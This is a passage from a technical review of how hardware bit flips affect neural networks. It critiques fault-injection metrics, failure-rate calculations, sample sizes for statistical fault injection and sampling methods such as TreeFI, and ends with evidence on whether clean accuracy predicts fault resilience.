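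Taheri and colleagues also propose a score called faulty distance:

faulty distance = (1 − cos θ) × (class number with the fault − class number in the golden run).

Here cos θ measures how similar the two lists of class probabilities are, and equals 1 when they are in the same proportions. The second factor is a problem because class numbers are only labels. If the probabilities are equally dissimilar, reading a handwritten 1 as a 9 scores eight times as much as reading it as a 2. Positive and negative distances also cancel, so large errors in both directions could produce an average near zero. The average was −0.04 for the 16-bit network and −0.53 for the 8-bit one, and Taheri and colleagues conclude that the 16-bit network is more reliable. Their SDC-1 rates of 78% and 88% are better evidence for that.

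A more useful approach is to weight errors by what the machine would do next. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated fault that made a network misread a truck as a bird, an error that might keep a car from braking. *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) turns this approach into a score. It does not count mistaking a bus for a cab as safety-critical, because the car would brake anyway, but it does count mistaking the bus for an albatross, because the car may not brake.

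One study tested 30 networks by flipping single bits in layer outputs. Without faults, as few as 5% of misclassifications were safety-critical, because networks mostly confuse similar things, such as cats and dogs. With faults, the share was as high as 40%, with errors such as classifying a man as a mushroom. The abstract gives the largest increase as a factor of four, so the 5% and the 40% probably come from different networks or datasets. The increase makes sense because a huge corrupted value leaves the class scores almost independent of the image.

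This is a good argument against dismissing hardware faults just because networks make mistakes anyway. But someone has to decide which confusions are dangerous, and that depends on the product. Confusing two kinds of traffic sign could be harmless or fatal. General image collections such as ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which Laskar and colleagues used, also contain many classes a car would never need.

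### Segmentation and object detection

If a single changed pixel counted as a failure in segmentation, almost any disturbance would be one. For DeepLabV3, Bolchini and colleagues adopt rules from earlier work by Burel, Evans and Anghel. An outcome is masked if every pixel keeps its label, and critical if at least 1% of pixels change or if a class appears in the image or disappears from it. All other outcomes are tolerable. In the PyTorch version, 79.9% of outcomes were masked and 1.35% were critical, which leaves about 19% tolerable.

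The rule on classes is meant to catch small but important objects, but it does so imperfectly. In an image of 500 by 375 pixels, 1% is 1,875 pixels, about the area of a square 43 pixels wide. If a fault erases a distant pedestrian smaller than that, the outcome is tolerable if another person remains in the image, but critical if nobody does, because the class "person" then disappears. A single stray pixel of a new class is also enough to make the outcome critical.

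Turco acknowledges that criticality is hard to define for segmentation. His group used its hand-labelled Faulty Output Dataset to test a detector that checks the area, position, symmetry and shape of each segmented region. The detector flagged 99.05% of the outputs that people had labelled critical and 1.83% of the others. So a program can reproduce these human judgements fairly well, at least for the one network in the dataset.

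An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Rech sorts errors from radiation-beam tests by their likely effect. Slightly shifting the box around a person is tolerable, missing a person is critical, and detecting an elephant that isn't there causes an unnecessary stop.

The usual accuracy measure for detectors is average precision. It pools the boxes from all images, ranks them by confidence, and summarises how many are right and how many real objects they cover. Qutub and colleagues show why this works badly for hardware faults. When they flipped single bits in the weights of YOLOv3, running on street scenes from the KITTI dataset, average precision fell from 89.4% to 34.4%. Yet in an example they analysed, only 3.2% of 1,000 images had corrupted predictions. Those images contained many false boxes, which ranked at the top because their confidence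 was close to 1.

Serious errors can also have little effect on average precision. In another detector, Faster R-CNN, faults in activations changed average precision by less than 0.1%, although they corrupted the detections in 0.7% of images. Those images lost about a third of their correctly detected objects on average.

The group's alternative, IVMOD, scores each image separately. An image counts as silently corrupted if no infinity or NaN occurred and either the number of false boxes or the number of missed objects differs from the fault-free run. The IVMOD rate is the share of such images, which ranged from 0.4% to 4.2% across the detectors.

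Under this rule, an image counts as corrupted even when the fault removes a false box, a side effect that Qutub and colleagues acknowledge. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* avoids this by counting only increases in errors. Neither version would count a fault that makes the detector miss one pedestrian but find another it had missed before, because the number of missed pedestrians stays the same.

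IVMOD also gives one extra box the same weight as a hundred, so Qutub and colleagues report severity separately. Counting false boxes can also mislead, because the area they cover matters more for a car that has to find free road. Among corrupted images, weight faults added an average of 198 false boxes to YOLOv3's output on the COCO dataset and only 59 on KITTI, but the false boxes covered 40% of the image on COCO and 81% on KITTI.

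How long an error lasts also matters, since a tracking program can ignore an object that appears in only one frame. In a further test on a 126-frame driving video, the group counted a false object only if it persisted in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames, or about half a second. About 3% of permanent faults in weights produced such an object, and nearly all of these objects covered more than 15% of the image.

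### The same average from very different faults

Averaging over faults and images discards information even when everyone agrees on what a failure is. The ReADLBench campaign on ResNet20 injected 16,627 faults and ran 10,000 images for each. Suppose that 1% of these classifications are SDC-1. Two very different sets of faults would fit this result:

- 166 faults ruin every image, and the other 16,461 do nothing.
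- All 16,627 faults ruin 100 images each.

In the concentrated case, a random fault has a 1% chance of making the network useless and is otherwise harmless. An engineer could protect the few dangerous bits, and a single test image with a known answer would expose a broken device. In the spread-out case, every fault causes errors on 1% of images, and there is no small set of bits to protect. If the vulnerable images differ from fault to fault, a self-test with 100 random images would miss a given fault about 37% of the time.

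(The concentrated case is slightly idealised. A wrecked network that always names the same one of ten equally common classes is still right a tenth of the time, so it would take about 185 such faults to reach 1%.)

Real campaigns probably lie closer to the concentrated case, because the highest exponent bits cause most of the damage. In the video test by Qutub and colleagues, a weight with its top exponent bit stuck at 1 had a 96% chance of producing a persistent ghost object. Other faults have little effect, such as one in the documentation of the suite's injection tool that changed the class of one image in 10,000. Researchers could use the same runs to produce a histogram of ruined images per fault, which would show this mixture where an average cannot.

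The same caution applies to large totals. Bolchini and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.28 percentage points between two copies of ResNet20 corresponds to 465,556 predictions. Just 47 faults that ruin the prediction for every image could produce that difference. Images tested under the same fault are not independent trials, which also affects the margin of error.

### From a percentage to a failure rate

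An SDC-1 rate is conditional on a fault occurring, so it doesn't account for how often faults occur, which is more often in a network with more bits in memory. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, showed how much this can distort comparisons of ordinary programs. The same argument applies to neural networks.

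Their simplest example is a program that stores the two letters of "Hi" in memory and then prints them. It uses 16 bits of memory for eight processor cycles, so there are 16 × 8 = 128 combinations of bit and moment at which a flip could occur. A flip does harm only if it hits a letter after it is stored and before it is read, which accounts for 48 combinations. The other 80, or 62.5%, are harmless. They then added four instructions that do nothing at the start of the program, which raised the total to 192 combinations. Only 48 are still harmful, so the harmless share rises to 75% even though the program is no safer.

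The same thing happened with a real protection method. In a test program called SYNC2, it raised the harmless share from 87.07% to 98.76%. But the protected version ran more than 30 times as long and used nearly twice the memory. The number of harmful combinations rose almost sixfold, so the program became more likely to fail even though the harmless share had improved.

Schirmeier and colleagues derive a better measure from basic probability. Let *w* be the number of possible faults, *F* the number that cause a failure, and *g* the small probability of each fault. Two faults in one short run are so unlikely that they can be neglected, which leaves

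P(failure) ≈ P(failure, given one fault) × P(one fault) ≈ (*F* / *w*) × (*g* × *w*) = *F* × *g*.

The size *w* cancels out, so the comparison depends on the number of harmful faults rather than their share. Researchers who test only a sample have to multiply the share of tested faults that caused a failure by the total number of possible faults before comparing two programs.

A network's weights normally stay in memory for as long as the device is on, so the calculation can be made per hour:

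failures per hour = fault rate per bit × number of bits × probability of failure per fault.

Suppose a bit flip causes a failure 1% of the time in an FP32 network with 268,346 weights, the size of the suite's ResNet20, and 0.2% of the time in one with 2,203,584 weights. Suppose also that the memory has no error correction and that every bit is equally likely to flip.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
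|---|---|---|
| Weights | 268,346 | 2,203,584 |
| Bits (32 per weight) | 8,587,072 | 70,514,688 |
| Assumed probability of failure per flip | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected number of harmful bits | 85,871 | 141,029 |
| FIT at 0.057 FIT per million bits | 0.0049 | 0.0080 |
| FIT at 4,788 FIT per million bits | 411 | 675 |

The larger network's failure percentage is one-fifth of the smaller network's, but it has 8.2 times as many bits, so it fails about 1.6 times as often (8.2 / 5 = 1.64).

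The last two rows, in failures per billion hours (FIT), use published fault rates for two kinds of memory. Schirmeier and colleagues average three field studies of DRAM, the main memory of most computers, to get 0.057 FIT per million bits. For SRAM, the faster memory inside chips, *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ that a bit flips in a nanosecond, or 4,788 FIT per million bits.

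The choice of memory changes both results by a factor of 84,000 but leaves the ratio between the networks at 1.64. A designer can therefore compare networks without knowing the exact fault rate, but needs that rate to check whether either network meets a limit, such as the 10 FIT that Li and colleagues cite for the main chip of a self-driving car. Published rates are unreliable. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also quote a 10% chance of at least one flip per month in a network with 10 million parameters, but their SRAM figure would give about 67% at 32 bits per parameter.

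The table applies only to unprotected memory, and the formula leaves out the processor. Taheri and colleagues extend the formula by calculating a separate product for each component of a chip and adding the results. In 2017 simulations of an AI chip called Eyeriss, Li and colleagues found that some on-chip buffers could raise the total failure rate more than a hundredfold, partly because the chip reads the same buffered value many times. *Thales* (2022) adds that a transient fault in a chip is more likely to reach some weights and activations than others, so a uniform random sample of them can give the wrong average.

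It is also easy to put an SDC-1 rate into the formula by mistake. That rate is a share of classifications, but the formula needs the share of faults that cause a failure. In the concentrated case above, both are about 1%. In the spread-out case, every fault eventually produces a wrong answer if it stays in memory, so the share of faults that cause a failure is close to 100%. Two networks of equal size with the same SDC-1 rate could therefore differ a hundredfold in how often a device develops a fault that causes wrong answers.

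Percentages can be compared fairly when the number of bits is the same, as with the five copies of ResNet20 or a single network before and after a change that adds no weights. Comparing architectures of different sizes requires first multiplying each percentage by the network's number of bits.

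## How many faults must be injected before a score can be trusted?

Nearly all published failure rates come from injecting a random sample of the possible faults, so two equally resilient networks can get different scores by chance. The sample size determines how large a difference between scores must be before it is good evidence of a difference in resilience.

### Counting the fault population

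ResNet20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each, and each bit can stick at 0 or at 1. That makes

268,346 × 32 × 2 = 17,174,144 possible stuck-at faults.

In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) injected every possible stuck-at fault into one network and ran the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each fault. This took about 37 days on a machine with a consumer graphics card. They could have skipped half of the runs, because a bit that sticks at the value it already holds changes nothing. They did the same for MobileNetV2, which has 141,029,376 possible stuck-at faults, in about 54 days.

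The number of possible faults depends on the fault model. With bit flips instead of stuck bits, ResNet20 has half as many. If two bits can stick at once, there are about 147 trillion pairs of faults, and testing them all would take the same machine more than 800,000 years. For transient faults, the count also includes every moment at which a fault could occur.

Exhaustive injection is therefore practical only for small networks and single faults. Its main use is to check sampling methods against a known answer.

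### The sample-size formula

The usual formula comes from *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues, 2009), a paper on integrated circuits. Researchers were already injecting random samples at the time, but they did not state how much confidence the results deserved. The formula is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p))).

- *n* is the number of faults to inject.
- *N* is the size of the fault population.
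- *e* is the margin of error as a fraction, so one percentage point is 0.01.
- *t* depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. At 99% confidence, about 99 of every 100 samples give an estimate within the margin of the true rate.
- *p* is the expected probability that a fault causes a failure. If nobody knows it in advance, researchers use 0.5, because that gives the largest sample.

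The usual margin of error for a proportion is t × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a finite population, this shrinks by a factor of √((N − n)/(N − 1)), since a sample that includes nearly every fault leaves little uncertainty. Setting the result equal to *e* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

For ResNet20, with a margin of one point at 99% confidence:

t²p(1 − p) = 2.58² × 0.25 = 1.6641

e²(N − 1) = 0.0001 × 17,174,143 = 1,717.41

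n = 17,174,144 / (1 + 1,717.41 / 1.6641) ≈ 16,625

The size of the network hardly affects the number of injections needed. MobileNetV2 has eight times as many faults but needs only 16,639 injections, and an infinitely large network would need 16,641. This explains why all the classifiers in ReADLBench have fault lists of about the same length.

Lowering the confidence level to 95% reduces the ResNet20 sample to about 9,600 faults. At the original confidence level, reducing the margin of error from 1 percentage point to 0.1 increases the sample to 1,517,100 faults, and reducing it to 0.01 increases the sample to 15.6 million, or 91% of the population.

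The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't account for any difference between the simulated faults and real ones.

### Why one sample cannot rank the layers

Ruospo and colleagues argue that a network-wide sample gives a valid failure rate for the network as a whole but not for its parts, although researchers often use one to identify the most vulnerable layer or bit. The sample-size formula treats each injection as a Bernoulli trial, a yes-or-no experiment with the same probability of "yes" every time. They borrow a textbook example in which police at a checkpoint count drivers without seat belts. One probability is enough if the police treat all drivers alike, but if they sort drivers by age, those under 20 may have a different probability from those in their fifties. Faults also differ, since a stuck exponent bit is much more dangerous than a stuck mantissa bit.

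A network-wide sample can't give reliable results for every layer and bit position, because some get too few faults. Unequal failure probabilities would not prevent fair results if enough faults landed in each group. ResNet20's first layer has only 432 weights, so it gets about 27 of the 16,625 faults, and the margin of error for 27 faults can be as wide as 25 percentage points. Each bit position gets about 520 faults, which is enough to show that bit 30 stands out but not to rank bits that rarely cause failures.

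The group's remedy is to apply the formula separately to each part of the network. They compared four plans on ResNet20, all designed for a one-point margin at 99% confidence:

| Plan | Separate samples | Injections | Share of all faults | Time at the exhaustive campaign's speed | Average margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 16,625 | 0.1% | 52 minutes | 1.57 points |
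| Each layer | 20 | 307,650 | 1.8% | 16 hours | 0.19 points |
| Each bit in each layer, p = 0.5 | 640 | 4,885,760 | 28.4% | 10.5 days | 0.06 points |
| Each bit in each layer, p estimated | 640 | 207,837 | 1.2% | 11 hours | 0.08 points |

The third plan requires many injections because it divides the population into small groups, and a larger share of a small group must be tested. In the first layer, each bit position has 864 possible stuck-at faults, and the formula requires testing 821 of them.

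The fourth plan saves most of that work by estimating *p* from the weights before any injection. For each bit position, the group calculated how much a flip would change a weight on average:

average change = (change from 0 to 1 × share of weights with a 0) + (change from 1 to 0 × share of weights with a 1).

They then rescaled these averages to values of *p* between 0 and 0.5. A low mantissa bit gets a value near 0, so it needs few injections. The plan assumes that a larger change in a weight makes a failure more likely. This is reasonable for FP32, but a poor estimate of *p* would make the sample too small.

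The group checked the plans by drawing ten samples under each one for ResNet20's first layer and comparing them with the exhaustive result. Only the network-wide plan had a margin above one point. Its margin was even larger on MobileNetV2, averaging 3.28 points per layer. The group reports margins of 0.01 points or less for the other plans on that network. For the plan that samples each layer, this is about a twentieth of what the formula would give at a failure rate near 1%, so the ResNet20 results are safer to rely on.

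Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023), in *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks*, found the same problem in U-Net, a segmentation network. An arbitrary random campaign and a badly planned statistical one both missed some of its critical features. With a properly divided sample of only 0.07% of the possible faults, they measured the vulnerability of each layer and bit to within one point.

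ReADLBench uses the network-wide plan for its ResNet20 comparison. Its fault list is therefore suitable for comparing whole networks, but an engineer who wants to protect only the weakest layers needs a new sample of faults.

### What a one-point margin means for rare failures

The one-point margin is a worst case, which applies when half of all faults cause a failure. The rates for stuck bits in weights are much lower. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, give the exhaustive SDC-1 rates as 1.16% for ResNet20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2. The margin shrinks at such rates, but it becomes larger relative to the rate itself. With 16,625 faults at 99% confidence:

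| True failure rate | Failures expected in the sample | Margin | Margin as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,313 | ±1.0 points | 2% |
| 10% | 1,663 | ±0.6 points | 6% |
| 1% | 166 | ±0.2 points | 20% |
| 0.1% | 17 | ±0.06 points | 63% |

If the true rate is 1%, the rate measured in a campaign will typically fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will typically fall between about 0.04% and 0.16%, so one network could appear four times as fragile as another when both have the same true rate.

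The difference between two networks' rates carries the uncertainty of both samples. If both rates are near 1% and the samples are separate, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.28 percentage points, the same as the gap between two of the retrained copies of ResNet20. But those copies shared a fault list, so both had the same number of faults in the dangerous bits, which removes some of the chance variation.

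At even lower rates the margin formula stops working. If a campaign finds no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the network could never fail. It is more useful to calculate the chance of that result directly. With a true rate of 0.028%, there would still be a 1% chance of seeing no failures in 16,625 injections, so seeing none supports only the claim that the rate is below about 0.03%.

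A better target for rare failures is a margin relative to the rate. To measure a rate *p* to within a tenth of its value at 99% confidence, a researcher needs about

n ≈ 2.58² × (1 − p) / (0.1² × p)

injections. That is about 66,000 for a rate of 1% and 665,000 for a rate of 0.1%. A well-protected network therefore needs a much larger sample than a fragile one. A study that uses 16,625 faults both before and after hardening measures the improved network with the lower relative precision.

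### Why more images add little precision

The 166 million classifications in the ReADLBench campaign on ResNet20 are not independent, because the 10,000 images run under each fault share the same corrupted weight and tend to fail together. If they were independent, the margin of error at a rate of 1% would be 0.002 percentage points, a hundred times smaller than in the table.

In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) published totals that show how strongly errors cluster in a few faults. They flipped 16,640 bits in the weights of ResNet18, one at a time, and ran 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for each flip. Of all the classifications, 2.46% were wrong, and all of these errors came from 826 of the faults. On average, each of those faults caused errors on about half of the images.

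The standard way to account for clustering uses the correlation *ρ* between two images' outcomes under the same fault. A campaign with *n* faults and *m* images per fault is worth

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent classifications. If each of the 826 faults spoiled exactly half of the images, *ρ* would be about 0.48, and any less even distribution would raise it. The 166.4 million classifications are therefore worth somewhere between 16,640 and about 34,500 independent ones. The margin on the 2.46% is 0.2 to 0.3 points, where a calculation that treated every classification as independent would give 0.003.

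Researchers measuring an average failure rate should therefore use their computing time to test more faults on fewer images. With 100 randomly chosen images per fault, the 166 million classifications for ResNet20 would cover 1.66 million faults, and the margin of error at a rate of 1% would fall from 0.2 points to about 0.02. The gain would be smaller in practice because graphics cards run small batches less efficiently. Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, provide some evidence that few images are enough. Their estimates for six networks changed by less than 0.05 points when they varied the number of images between 20 and 200.

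### Stopping when the margin is small enough

The iterative method by Ruospo and colleagues uses the fact that rare failures have a smaller absolute margin of error. It starts with a small sample, estimates the failure rate, and uses that estimate in place of *p* = 0.5 to decide how many more faults to inject. In one run on ResNet20, the first 670 faults gave a failure rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points. Another 206 faults reduced the margin to 0.98 points, and the process stopped.

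Over ten runs, the method needed 980 injections on average to reach a one-point margin of error, compared with 16,625 for the fixed sample. For a margin of 0.1 points, the method needed 69,959 instead of 1,517,100.

The first comparison makes the iterative method look better than it is, because the method saved injections by stopping at a much less precise result. The run that stopped after 876 faults estimated the rate at 1.28% ± 0.98 points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The fixed sample of 16,625 faults would have given a margin of about 0.2 points. The iterative method is more useful with a target margin of 0.1 points, where a fixed sample would require far more injections than necessary.

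The iterative method loses its advantage over a fixed sample when the target is very strict and the fault list is small. MobileNetV2's first layer has 55,296 possible faults, and both methods require injecting over 99% of them for a margin of error of 0.01 points. In a layer with 26 million possible faults, the iterative method requires injecting about 24% of them, compared with 86% for the fixed sample.

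The stopping rule can also end testing too early if the first round finds no failures. The measured margin of error is then zero, which satisfies the rule even though the sample may have been too small to catch any. A minimum sample size, or a confidence interval that remains valid when there are no failures, would prevent this.

### TreeFI: sampling by value

Bires and colleagues account for the value that the fault corrupts. Flipping bit 30 turns an activation of 0, which is common after ReLU, into 2. The same flip turns 0.05 into 1.7 × 10³⁷ and shrinks 3 to practically zero. If these activations are in the same layer, a plan that samples by layer and bit groups all three faults together, although only the second is likely to seriously disrupt the network's output.

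Their method, TreeFI, works in five steps:

1. Run the network without faults and record how often each value occurs in each layer.
2. For each layer and bit, divide the values into intervals within which a flip has a similar numerical effect. A regression tree, a simple algorithm that splits data where the outcome changes most, finds the boundaries.
3. Give each interval a risk score *r* between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change.
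4. Assign injections in proportion to W × √(r(1 − r)), where *W* is the share of values in the interval. Common intervals with uncertain outcomes get the most.
5. Inject the faults, measure the failure rate in each interval, and average these rates using *W* as the weight.

The first three steps need no fault injection. The last step corrects for the uneven sampling, which would otherwise give too much weight to intervals with many injections.

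Bires and colleagues compared the three methods' estimates with the results of their exhaustive campaign of 9,437,184 injections into the activations of ResNet8. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card. The Turin group's plan with estimated *p* needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours, and the iterative method needed 979,021 injections and over nine and a half hours. All three had average errors below one point. TreeFI was the most accurate in the most vulnerable layers and for bit 30.

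That accuracy came largely from the weighting in step 5. When Bires and colleagues applied the same weighting to the older plan's results on part of a transformer, the estimates then matched TreeFI's. Researchers could therefore improve some existing results without injecting more faults.

The savings are smaller for stuck or flipped bits in weights, the faults ReADLBench covers, because weights vary less in value. TreeFI needed on average 11 times fewer injections than the older plan for weights, compared with 45 times fewer for activations. It had no exhaustive reference to check its weight estimates against, but they were within 0.05 points of those from the two older methods on average.

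The user must choose two settings that determine the risk scores. Of the 88 combinations that Bires and colleagues tried on ResNet8, 60 stayed within one point of the exhaustive result for every layer and bit. Most of the failures came from settings that concentrated the injections in too few intervals. For a large network, nobody has an exhaustive result to check the scores against, so cautious settings are the better choice.

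### DEAR-CNN: choosing the images

Bellarmino and colleagues reduce the number of images instead, and count a fault as critical if it changes the prediction for at least one image in the test set. By this measure, 5% of the faults in ResNet18 were critical, twice the share of classifications that went wrong. The formula for failures per hour should use the share of critical faults rather than the SDC-1 rate.

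A fault that disrupts the classification of only a few images is most likely to affect those that are already hard to classify. The group scored each image by how far the predicted probabilities were from the true label, then selected images with middling scores. These images lie close to the boundary between two classes. On ResNet18, 211 of them revealed 784 of the 785 critical faults in one fault list, while 211 random images revealed only 507. With three other fault lists, the selected images missed at most six critical faults.

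The method works less well on some networks. For MobileNetV2, a selection of 14% of the test images missed 492 of 1,614 critical faults. A larger selection of 53% found them all.

The selected images are also unsuitable for estimating an average SDC-1 rate, because difficult images change class more easily than ordinary ones. Bellarmino and colleagues found that the selected images overestimate the share of wrong classifications, while random images give an unbiased estimate.

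### DeepVigor+: calculating instead of injecting

DeepVigor+ replaces most of the injections with calculation. For each filter it examines, it determines which errors a single flipped bit could add to the filter's output, rounding each to a power of two. It then adds errors of different sizes to the output, searching for the smallest positive error and the smallest negative error that change the predicted class. The filter's vulnerability is the share of possible errors beyond those limits. One short search covers every bit of every weight in the filter, which would otherwise require thousands of injections.

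Ahmadilivani and colleagues also sample the filters, and need 15 to 27 times fewer simulations than the Turin group's plan with estimated *p*. A full analysis took 9 to 46 minutes per network on an A100, an older data-centre graphics card.

They checked the method by injecting every possible bit flip into 15% of the filters. The average error per filter was 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points, which they consider acceptable because it is below the customary limit of one point. But the estimated vulnerabilities of the six networks were only 1.19% to 2.76%. For VGG-16, the average error per filter was 0.94 points, and the estimated vulnerability of the whole network was 1.19%.

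Estimation errors for individual filters could partly cancel out in the average for a network, but one of the two causes the group identifies always pushes the estimate up. DeepVigor+ counts every very large error as a failure, although some leave the prediction unchanged. It also covers only single bit flips in the convolutional layers of FP32 image classifiers.

It may still be useful for a quick search for weak layers, which researchers can then test by injection. A random sample of 16,625 faults is safer for estimating the failure rate of a whole network. Testing that many faults on ResNet20 would take less than an hour at the speed of the exhaustive campaign, and the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points when the failure rate is near 1%.

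## Does accuracy without faults predict behaviour under faults?

Developers already measure every network's accuracy without faults. If more accurate networks also withstood hardware faults better, developers could choose between two networks without injecting any faults. The retraining experiment behind ReADLBench bears on a narrower question, whether networks with equal accuracy are equally resilient.

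### Five copies of ResNet20

Bolchini and colleagues compared five ResNet20 networks trained in PyTorch on CIFAR-10, all about 91% accurate. They injected the same 16,627 stuck-at faults into each one, which produced 166,270,000 classifications per network.

The same faults had different effects on different networks. In one pair, the SDC-1 rates differed by 0.28 percentage points, which the group translates into 465,556 predictions. That count is exactly 0.28% of the total, so the group evidently calculated it from the rounded percentage. If the two rates average about 1%, close to the 1.16% that the exhaustive campaign found on another ResNet20, they are roughly 1.14% and 0.86%, and the weaker network makes about a third more wrong predictions under faults than the stronger one.

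The group also reports that faults had less effect on networks trained with a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, while Adam adapts the step to each weight. Networks trained with Adam masked at least 12% more faults than those trained with SGD and made fewer wrong predictions. It is unclear whether the 12% is in percentage points or relative to the SGD result. Starting from the 42% of faults masked in the suite's released ResNet20, a 12% increase would give 54% if it is in percentage points and 47% if it is relative.

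Masking more faults does not by itself make a network safer, because non-critical faults also leave the predicted class unchanged. Bolchini and colleagues attribute the differences between the copies to their weight distributions but don't explain what Adam changes. Adam may leave more filters that output zero for every image, and many faults in such filters would have no effect.

### Could the gap be chance?

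The errors cluster in a few faults, so the strength of the evidence for the 0.28-point gap depends on the number of faults, not the 166 million classifications.

Suppose each fault either ruins a network completely or does nothing, and the share of faults that ruin a network averages 1% across the two networks. About 190 faults would then ruin the weaker network and 143 would ruin the stronger one. If each network were tested with a separate list of faults, that difference would be right at the edge of the 99% margin of error.

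The shared list makes the comparison more sensitive. A fault that ruins both networks doesn't help to tell them apart. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, therefore counts only the faults that ruin one network and spare the other:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Here *b* is the number of faults that ruin only the weaker network, and *c* is the number that ruin only the stronger one. A difference is significant at the 99% level if *z* is about 2.58 or more.

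| Faults that ruin both | Only the weaker (*b*) | Only the stronger (*c*) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 143 | 2.58 |
| 50 | 140 | 93 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 90 | 43 | 4.08 |
| 143 | 47 | 0 | 6.86 |

The overlap is probably large. Bit 30 is 0 in almost every weight of any trained network. A list of this length contains about 260 faults in which that bit sticks at 1, and those faults are dangerous in both copies.

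Five networks form ten pairs, and the result would be weaker if the group picked this pair because its gap was large. A stricter threshold of about 3.29 would then be fair, though the gap still passes if at least 65 faults ruin both networks. The average rate could also be higher than 1%, particularly if the injector flipped the listed bits instead of holding them, and this would weaken the result too. At 2.5%, roughly 400 faults would ruin each network, and about 250 of them would have to be the same for both networks for the gap to reach even the ordinary threshold.

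The gap is therefore probably a real difference between two sets of weights. The test cannot show whether the training settings caused it.

### The optimiser or the random seed?

The gap could also come from the random initial weights. Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, trained twenty copies of VGG12, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. They flipped random bits across all the weights, with 50 trials at each bit error rate, to find the highest rate at which a copy's classification error rose by less than 0.5% of its original value. That rate varied by up to a factor of four between copies.

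That threshold is very strict. With an original error of about 8%, a relative rise of 0.5% is 0.04 percentage points, or four images in 10,000, so some of the spread may be noise. When the researchers allowed a 10% rise from a common baseline, or about 80 images, all twenty copies reached the limit at error rates within a factor of 1.5 of each other. The seed therefore matters most to designers who can accept almost no loss of accuracy.

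Even so, five networks are too few to compare optimisers, because each optimiser needs several seeds. Pyne and colleagues recommend testing fault tolerance again after every retraining. They warn that assuming fault tolerance stays constant could be dangerous in, for example, a self-driving car whose network is regularly updated.

An earlier thesis from Turin, supervised by one of the suite's later developers, found the opposite ranking of optimisers. In *Study and analysis of training strategies*, Cerón Viveros (2021) trained ResNet18 with each of four optimisers and zeroed up to 1% of its 11 million parameters. SGD gave the most resilient network, followed by Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam.

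The two results may be compatible because the faults differ. Setting a weight to zero removes only that weight's contribution, so it does the most damage in a network that relies on a few large weights. A stuck exponent bit can turn even a tiny weight into an enormous one. An optimiser could therefore protect against one fault and not the other. The networks in the thesis also differed in accuracy, with the RMSprop network reaching only about 78%, so the thesis's ranking does not isolate the optimiser's effect.

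Cerón Viveros suspected that large weights made networks less resilient to faults, because the total magnitude of the weights was 26 for SGD and 3,069 for Adam, with the other two optimisers in between, in the order he would expect. To check, he injected faults into one SGD network at several stages of its training. The magnitude fell during training, but resilience did not improve, and the copy from the earliest stage was the most resilient. He took this as a refutation, but the evidence is weak because the magnitude fell only from about 32 to 25, while the optimisers differed more than a hundredfold.

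The early copy's success also shows why resilience alone is not enough to judge a network. A network that gives the same answer to every image is useless, yet a fault will hardly ever change its prediction.

### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal resilience

Accuracy on clean images measures only whether the correct class has the highest score for each image. It doesn't measure the sizes of the weights and activations or the gap between the top two scores, all of which affect what a fault does.

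Changing how a network's weights are stored can change its behaviour under faults without changing any of its fault-free predictions. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) multiplies weights by a constant before storing them and divides by the same constant before use. Without scaling, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁷. Multiplying the weight by 2¹²⁰ for storage raises its stored exponent from 122 to 242, or 11110010 in binary. The four highest exponent bits are now all 1, so flipping any of them makes the number smaller. The largest increase a single flip can now cause is a factor of 2⁸, which gives 12.8 after the division.

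The scaling method multiplies and divides by a power of two, which causes no rounding here, so the scaled and unscaled networks classify every image identically when there are no faults. In tests on four networks with random bit flips in the weights, scaling raised FP32 accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points. Networks that agree on every test image without faults can therefore still differ greatly in resilience.

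The gap between a network's top two scores affects whether a moderate disturbance changes its answer. Suppose one network scores an image of a car 9.0 for "car" and 2.0 for "truck", and another scores it 5.1 and 5.0. Both classify it correctly, but if a fault adds 0.5 to the "truck" score, only the second network changes its answer. A wide gap doesn't protect against much larger faults, such as one that multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸.

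*From Arithmetic to Logic* names four properties that improve resilience to bit flips: lower precision, sparser connections, bounded activations and fewer successive layers. Changing any of these has little or no effect on accuracy in some networks and a large effect in others, so a network's accuracy does not reliably indicate whether it has these properties.

### Accuracy and resilience across thirty networks

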